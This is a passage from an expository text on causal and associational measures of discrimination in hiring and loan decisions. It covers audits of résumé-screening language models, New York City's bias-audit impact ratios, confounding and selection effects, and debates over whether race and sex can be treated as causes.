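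The failure here comes from biased outcomes, not from confounding. Employers tended to prefer applicants who spoke Spanish, but this skill was equally common at all ages in the audit, so Sariola and colleagues had to create confounding to study it. They dropped some résumés to produce a sample in which 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points when judged against the employers' decisions, but younger applicants by 27 points when judged against the corrected decisions. The employers' replies are real, but the imbalance in Spanish skills is simulated and nearly as extreme as the imbalance in conviction rates in the hiring example.

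#### Loan decisions

Kareem and Çeliktaş make a similar comparison with real German loan records. The equalised-odds gap between men and women was 7.2 percentage points, close to the 8.7-point gap in approval rates. Both were far below the causal harm rate of 20.4%, but that rate is on a different scale. They say a disallowed direct effect of sex is present in this test, but they don't make clear whether they assumed this effect or added it to the data. Nobody knows the true effect of sex on these loans, so the comparison can't show that the associational measures understated it.

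Their synthetic applicants are more informative, because the equations that produced them are known. In the baseline version, gender influences approval only through debt and credit scores, and the harm rate is 1.2%. The software still approves 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, a ratio of 0.79, which just fails the four-fifths rule. When Kareem and Çeliktaş add a direct penalty for women, approval rates change to 45.0% and 16.3%, a ratio of 0.36. Comparing approval rates therefore detects the direct penalty easily, but it also flags the baseline version, which has no such penalty. Someone who objects to the use of credit scores might consider that flag justified.

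The two papers show that associational and causal measures can disagree about the same decisions, but the clearest cases depend on simulation. Neither paper found a real dataset in which confounding hid a known penalty.

### Scoring the same file twice

The experiment is much easier to run when software makes the decision. An auditor can submit the same application with and without a conviction and compare the results. This reveals both potential outcomes, H(C=0) and H(C=1), for the same applicant, which is impossible with a human employer who remembers the first application.

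If software made the decisions in the hiring example, an auditor could run all 20,000 applications through it twice, once with a conviction on every file and once with none. The hiring rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%, the same as in the random trial. The auditor would not need to know that gender was the confounder, because editing the files breaks the link between gender and convictions. The auditor could also answer the question in Cathy Carson's case this way, by changing only the race on one person's file.

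Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor may need to score each version several times. If the software ranks applicants for a fixed number of interviews, the result also depends on who else is in the pool. Editing a file changes only what is written in it, so a test that adds a conviction but leaves the work history alone measures a direct effect, as Pager's did.

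#### Language models that read résumés

Audits of language models have mostly varied race and gender, and none seems to have repeated Pager's experiment by adding a criminal record. The omission is surprising because adding a record takes only one line of text, and the field experiments provide a human benchmark.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models released over three years, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model, in a design based on a well-known field experiment with human employers. The only model from 2023 called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, a gap similar to the one among human employers. Later models called back applicants with Black-sounding names more often. The paper tentatively attributes this reversal to changes in how developers trained the models after 2023.

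Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua propose a measure that suits this kind of result in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*. They subtract the total effect of the sensitive attribute on human decisions from its total effect on the software's decisions. A result near zero means that the software has reproduced the existing discrimination without adding to it, which roughly describes the 2023 model. Their own experiments use synthetic data. With real employers, the calculation requires a good estimate of the effect on human decisions, and old hiring records have all the confounding problems that an audit avoids.

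Other recent results are mixed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank equally qualified candidates. The models did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected members of different groups at different rates, sometimes favouring groups that have historically faced discrimination. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, argues that the evidence is hard to interpret because many researchers test a single condition and few check that their test could detect bias. A criminal record might be a good check, because a test that finds no penalty for a serious conviction may be too insensitive to find one for a name.

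#### Disparities among real applicants

A Stanford study examined hiring software in everyday use. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI, and that most of them rely on the same few vendors. Teachout (2026), in *Study Finds Extensive Racial Bias by AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the researchers analysed 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers and found "substantial evidence of racial disparities".

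Teachout describes this as routine discrimination against racial minorities. That may be right, but the disparities alone are not enough to show it, because real applicants of different races can also differ in experience, education and the jobs they apply for. With four million applications, the disparities are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect these other differences.

The Stanford study can still detect harm that an audit with swapped names would miss. Suppose software ignores names but rejects people who live far from the workplace. Swapping the name on a file would change nothing, so the software would pass the audit, yet it could turn away far more applicants of one race than another. Whether that disparity is unlawful would depend on whether the job justifies the distance rule.

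### What a bias audit has to report

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance, according to the recruitment blog RecruitmentZilla.

The city's rules require an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not criminal records. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one.

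Many employers seem to ignore even these duties. RecruitmentZilla cites a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller's auditors found 17 violations among 32 employers where the city had found one.

The impact ratio is the same calculation used in the federal four-fifths rule, which is part of the guidelines that the EEOC was close to withdrawing in October 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Civil Rights Act still prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and workers can still sue over them, but they may find it harder to get help from the federal government.

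#### What passing means

If the employer in the hiring example used software in New York City, the published impact ratio for women would be 0.81. A voluntary calculation comparing people with and without convictions would give 0.87, which is also above four fifths.

An auditor who scored every file twice would get very different results. For convictions, the ratio would be 0.28. To test gender, the auditor would mark all 20,000 applicants as women and then as men, without changing their criminal records. The software would hire 3% of them when they were marked as women and 13% when they were marked as men, a ratio of 0.23.

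The passing ratios show that the software selected the groups for jobs at similar rates from this pool, which matters to anyone concerned with equal outcomes. But without random assignment, they don't establish that the attribute has little effect.

Even with random assignment, a ratio above four fifths does not rule out a real penalty. In Decker and colleagues' online test, women with a prison record received about a fifth fewer favourable replies than women without one, yet the ratio was still just above four fifths.

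Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If a tool selects each applicant with a 10% chance regardless of group, and each of two groups has 100 applicants, the ratio will fall below four fifths about half the time. A biased tool can also pass by chance.

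## Whether gender and race can be confounded or intervened on

People get criminal convictions partway through life, after many other things have shaped both their records and their job prospects. Most fairness audits concern gender and race, which are usually settled at birth. Nabi and Shpitser exempt gender from their objection to demographic parity because, in their view, it is "randomized at conception" and confounding is therefore irrelevant.

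If they are right, gender and hiring have no common cause, so the observed difference between men and women is the total effect of gender. Confounding then can't make demographic parity misleading, but demographic parity can still miss direct discrimination when an indirect effect offsets it, as when the penalty for convictions hides the employer's preference for men.

### Race and family background

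In most causal graphs in the fairness literature, arrows lead out of race and none lead into it. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call this assumption ancestral closure, meaning that the sensitive attribute shares no cause with any other variable. Researchers usually also assume that the unrecorded influences on different variables are independent. Together, the two assumptions imply that if the members of one group had been born into the other, they would on average have turned out like its actual members. Normally only a randomised trial justifies such a strong claim.

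The claim is hard to believe for race. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the race a child is born to is correlated with the family's education, class and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything that happens later. Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed a well-known causal definition of fairness in 2017, suggested adding the parents' race to the list of sensitive attributes. But the parents' race is correlated with the same things one generation earlier.

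Suppose an employer ignores race but hires 10% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods and 20% from rich ones. If 70% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants grew up in poor neighbourhoods, the hiring rates are 13% and 17%, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. Someone who thinks of race as ancestry or appearance might call the four-point gap spurious. Someone who thinks being born Black in the United States includes being born into certain circumstances would look at the same hiring records and call the gap an effect of race.

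In this example, family background widens the gap between the groups. It could also hide a penalty, for instance if a minority consisted largely of immigrants admitted for their skills.

### Who gets into the data

Even if gender is random at birth, it may not be random among the people in a dataset. Fawkes and colleagues use the example of applicants to law school, who must first go to college and take an entrance test. Some of the men who applied might never have considered a career in law if they had been born female. In the 1950s, most men who went to college would probably not have gone if they had been women. The women who did apply had overcome obstacles that the men had not, so the two groups may differ in ability or determination even if men and women in general do not.

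The next table applies this to hiring. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could apply for jobs in a trade, and half of each group has the right skills. All the men apply. The trade has a bad reputation among women, so only 400 of the skilled women and 100 of the unskilled women apply. The employer hires women at three quarters of the rate for equally skilled men.

| Applicants | Number | Hiring rate | Hires |
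|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled men | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Unskilled men | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Skilled women | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Unskilled women | 100 | 3% | 3 |

The employer hires 12% of the men and 12.6% of the women, so demographic parity almost holds. If all 1,000 women had applied, the rate for women would have been 9%, which is 0.75 of the rate for men and fails the four-fifths rule. Skill has the same role here as gender has in the conviction example, although gender doesn't influence skill and the two are unrelated in the population.

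Fawkes and colleagues worked out when a dataset escapes this problem. Let A be a person's sex at birth, X their other traits and S(a) whether they would be in the dataset if their sex were a. If sex is random at birth, it stays as good as random within the dataset only when, for all traits x and both sexes a and a′:

P(S(a)=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a) = P(S(a′)=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a′)

The formula divides the chance that women with traits x are in the data by the average chance for women. This ratio would have to be the same if those women had been born male and were compared with the average for men. A full census or a random sample of the population meets this condition. Otherwise, it holds only if several influences happen to balance.

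The Adult dataset of US census records fails the test. Its compilers included everyone who met certain rules, such as having worked more than zero hours. A woman who met the rules was therefore certain to be included, but women overall were only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the data. For the condition to hold, the same woman would have needed a probability of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, of being included had she been born male. No probability can exceed 1, so no causal model with ancestral closure and independent unrecorded influences can give the right answers for these data.

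This result undermines the estimates that Nabi and Shpitser made from the Adult dataset, because their formulas for path-specific effects depend on those assumptions. It does not show how large the errors are.

It also affects Kusner's definition, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their sensitive attribute had been different. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if a developer enforces this definition using a model that makes both assumptions, the predictions satisfy demographic parity in the data. If the assumptions are false, the developer may achieve only demographic parity.

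The resulting predictions can themselves be unfair. For example, an applicant whose disability halves their study time, but who still earned good enough grades to apply to law school, would probably have been an outstanding candidate without the disability. A model that treats disability as random among applicants would instead compare them with an average applicant who has no disability.

### A startup where two differences cancel

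Plečko and Bareinboim allow for such associations in their standard fairness model, a template for causal graphs. In the model, a two-headed arrow between the sensitive attribute and the confounders represents shared causes that the analyst has not recorded and need not name. They mention China's one-child policy, which changed the ratio of boys to girls mainly in cities and so made gender correlate with location.

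These associations also appear in real data. Sex is associated with age and race in the Adult dataset, and race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS records from Florida. All four are highly significant, but with thousands of records, even a weak association would be.

In their analysis of US government employees in 2018, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The spurious part of this gap, due to age, race and nationality, was about $1,700, with a margin of error of $955. Confounding by these three variables was therefore small compared with the direct effect of gender, which they estimated at almost $10,000.

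The spurious part can be much larger in principle, as in the imaginary startup that hires accountants by their test scores. Let u and v be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On an arbitrary scale, the model is:

Age = u for men, and u − 1 for women

Test score = age + v for men, and age + v + 1 for women

P(H=1) = e^score / (1 + e^score)

Women lose one point because they are younger on average, but gain one because they outperform men of the same age. These effects cancel, so everyone's score is u + v, and averaging over u and v gives a hiring rate of 72.4% for both men and women. The next table shows the two effects separately.

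| Ages of the applicants | If they perform as men of that age | If they perform as women of that age |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ages | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| Women's ages | 50.0% | 72.4% |

If the men performed on the test as women of their age do, their hiring rate would rise by 15.0 percentage points. This is the indirect effect of gender through the test. Replacing their ages with women's ages would lower the rate by the same amount, which is the spurious part. Plečko and Bareinboim report 14 points for each, slightly less than their equations imply. Starting from the women instead gives 22.4 points for each part.

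Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly. The startup also passes this test if a certifier decides that people with the same test score are similar.

In the equations, one hidden coin toss determines both gender and age. The coin toss represents selection rather than anything that happens at birth, since the women who leave accountancy early are missing from the older applicants. An analyst who has recorded ages can compare men and women of the same age and see that the women perform better. In the trade example, the analyst could do the same only with a good measure of skill.

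### No causation without manipulation

Some statisticians object to the whole idea of an effect of gender or race. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and Holland discussed it in a 1986 paper. Applied to race, the argument is roughly this:

1. Something can be a cause only if an experimenter could, at least in principle, give the same person either value of it.
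2. Nobody can give an existing person a different race, and someone born with a different race would arguably be a different person.
3. Race therefore isn't a cause of anything that happens to a person.

Pearl and several philosophers reject the requirement that an experimenter be able to make the change. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) repeats Weinberger's smoking example. Researchers aren't allowed to make people smoke, but they can learn the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar nonsmokers. This works even if a particular smoker would have been a very different person without the habit.

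One could also challenge the claim that race cannot be changed, by imagining a doctor who alters the genes of a fetus. But courts and social scientists do not have this kind of change in mind when they ask whether an employer discriminated.

The smoking example answers the demand for a feasible experiment, but it leaves a harder problem. Everyone knows what it would mean for a smoker not to smoke, but to say what it would mean for an applicant to be of a different race, we have to decide whether their name, accent, school and neighbourhood would change too.

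### Traits that are part of the attribute

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They start with the example of religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, and we can't say what it would be without them. A researcher studying how being Catholic affects someone's life could draw arrows from "Catholic" to both in a causal diagram, but this would treat parts of Catholicism as separate events that it causes.

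Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about the Berkeley admissions, where the usual graph has an arrow from gender to choice of department. In their view, the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If women and men applied to mathematics equally often, gender would mean something different, so the effect of sex in that imagined world tells us little about discrimination in ours.

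Mossé and colleagues set out the argument for race as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes someone to treat them worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that an intervention could change it without also intervening on the model's other variables.
3. Race is partly made up of social facts such as names, schooling and employment, so no intervention can change it separately from them.
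4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann look for a non-causal explanation, which means giving up the causal definition of discrimination or reinterpreting it. Either option has a major drawback, since audit studies and US courts both rely on that definition. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described its test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

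#### Is race made up of social facts?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the claim about social facts with an example about earlobes. A professor who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but we wouldn't consider this morally comparable to sex discrimination. That would change if attached earlobes began to determine what subjects people studied and how others treated them. They conclude that sex must be more than a bodily trait, because otherwise discriminating by sex would be no worse than discriminating by earlobe shape.

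A defender of causal graphs could accept the example but reject the conclusion. The social history of a trait may explain why discrimination based on it is so wrong, while the trait is still something simple that an employer notices.

Weinberger similarly treats a name as a signal of race rather than a component of it, so researchers can change the name without changing race. Mossé and colleagues reply that he would also have to treat schools, income and social position as mere signals. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

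#### Two levels of description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is partly made up of social facts, but argue that modularity is needed only among variables in the same model. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at a crimson one. We can say it pecks because the object is red or because it is crimson, but we can't treat "red" and "crimson" as separate causes, since nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. The solution is two models, one with colours and one with shades, and a rule that assigns each shade to a colour.

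The colour model is valid if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird. Similarly, one model could contain race and another could contain names, schools and neighbourhoods. An audit that changes the name on a résumé measures the effect of race if other ways of changing the applicant's race would affect callbacks about equally.

This is probably the best reply to the argument, because it keeps the causal definition of discrimination without denying that race is a social category. Its weakness is that it requires different changes to have equal effects. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" might lower callbacks by three points, and "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, by six. The effect of race would then depend on how we weighted the two changes. Mossé and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether the effects are similar enough.

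Intervening on an attribute also requires deciding what else should change with it. In *Bostock*, an employer fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

The same question arises if an audit sends a man and a woman to interviews where both wear skirts and makeup and give identical answers. The audit holds clothing constant, but most people would say it tests the employer's reaction to a man in a skirt. Mossé and colleagues conclude that these choices are partly moral, and that a causal model can only make them explicit.

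### What the decision-maker perceives

Although Rubin is associated with the slogan "no causation without manipulation," he and James Greiner proposed a way to study race as a cause in a 2011 paper. They suggested measuring the effect of the race a decision-maker perceives, instead of the person's own race, because an experimenter can change that perception, for instance by changing the name on a file.

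*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) develops this idea for automated decisions. It defines a decision process as fair if a specific change to the perceived attribute, at a specific time, has no average effect. The analyst has to choose the moment of perception, such as when the employer opens the application or when the interview begins. Anything settled before that moment can be a confounder, while anything later may result from the perception.

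The result depends heavily on where in the hiring process the analysis starts. If interviewers give women unfairly low scores and the employer then hires strictly by score, an analyst who starts after the interview will find no discrimination. Starting later makes it easier to adjust for confounders, because more of the applicant's history is already on record, but it excludes any earlier discrimination.

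This choice also affects whether gender is confounded. If the intervention takes place at conception, schooling and criminal records come afterwards and are mediators. If it takes place when an employer reads the file, they come before it and confound the comparison between people the employer sees as men and as women. In the hiring example, men's and women's observed hiring rates differ by only 1.2 points, but changing the gender marked on every file raises the rate from 3% to 13%. Demographic parity is therefore a reasonable test for the total effect of gender since birth but a poor one for the effect of perceived gender at the moment of decision.

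Perceived attributes work well in a lawsuit, which usually concerns what one employer did rather than what schools did years earlier. They would be too narrow for someone who cares about accumulated disadvantage. Mossé and colleagues also doubt that using perceived attributes avoids the constitution objection. A name can change how a recruiter interprets the applicant's university and home town, so perceived race may be as hard to isolate as race itself.

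Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that a name and a postcode may convey race in different ways and produce different effects. They assume that the decision about one applicant doesn't depend on the other applicants. A recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women might break this assumption by judging the fourth more favorably, or by feeling that it is time to hire a man.

### Why convictions are easier to handle

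These objections largely don't apply to a conviction. It happens on a particular day, and a jury could have acquitted the same person. Researchers can add a conviction to an invented application without changing the applicant's name or gender, as they did in the field experiments. Social institutions produce convictions, but a conviction doesn't consist of someone's schooling or neighbourhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument applies at most to the legal consequences of a conviction, such as exclusion from certain jobs, which are arguably part of what a conviction is.

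Even so, "having a conviction" may violate an assumption that Rahmattalabi and Xiang list, which is that a treatment does not come in several "flavors" with different effects. A conviction for drug dealing may have different effects from one for a minor theft, and a conviction at 17 that ended someone's education may have different effects from one at 40 that did not.

In the hiring example, the employer would hire 3.5% of applicants if everyone had a conviction. Suppose 80% of the convictions are for minor offences, and the employer would hire 4% of applicants with minor convictions and 1.5% of those with serious ones. A trial that assigned the two kinds equally often would give a rate of 2.75% under the same hiring rule. Both averages are correct, but they are for different mixtures of offences.

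Having no conviction is just as vague. The person may never have committed a crime, or may have committed one and escaped arrest. Their life could differ between these cases, even if the employer sees the same empty record.

The audits varied what applicants told employers, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's imagined trial varies the conviction itself, which can harm an applicant even if the employer never learns of it. The two are equivalent in their example only because Nabi and Shpitser stipulate that nothing else about the applicants matters.

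These ambiguities are easier to settle than the ones about race. An auditor can specify a single felony for theft from two years ago, disclosed on the application form, and most readers will agree on what that means.

### How much weight an uncertain graph can bear

Auditors who can't run an experiment have to rely on a causal graph, which may be wrong. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Humility* that when a conclusion passes from a technical report to managers or regulators, "We found no causal path from race under this model" can easily become "race has no effect". They argue that such a claim should carry only as much authority as the evidence for the graph supports.

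They ask institutions to disclose the assumptions that could change the result and to let others challenge the graph with plausible alternatives. "Unresolved" should be an acceptable finding, and any action should reflect both the strength of the evidence and the possible harm. They also propose a "Causal Card" to keep the qualifications from getting lost. It records the claim, the graphs considered, the important omissions and how far the finding depends on them.

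Zanna and colleagues demonstrate the problem by running three algorithms that infer causal graphs on the Adult dataset.

| Algorithm | Directed paths to income |
|---|---|
| PC | From sex, both directly and through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | From sex directly, none from race |
| FCI | From marital status only, with most other relationships unresolved |

An institution that used only GES might report that race does not affect income, and one that used only FCI could report the same about sex. The card for this example instead describes the evidence as sensitive to assumptions or unresolved, and rules out an unqualified claim based on any single graph.

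The demonstration is a fairly easy case, because nobody would audit an employer using a graph that an algorithm drew unaided. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three graphs are equally plausible, and they haven't tested whether the cards would change anyone's decisions. They also give no general rule for which alternative graphs are worth considering, so a company accused of discrimination could keep proposing new graphs.

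Zanna and colleagues recognise that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty to delay a remedy. They reply that uncertainty can be a reason for extra precautions when a system might be causing serious harm, and that failing to prove discrimination under one graph does not prove that the system is fair.
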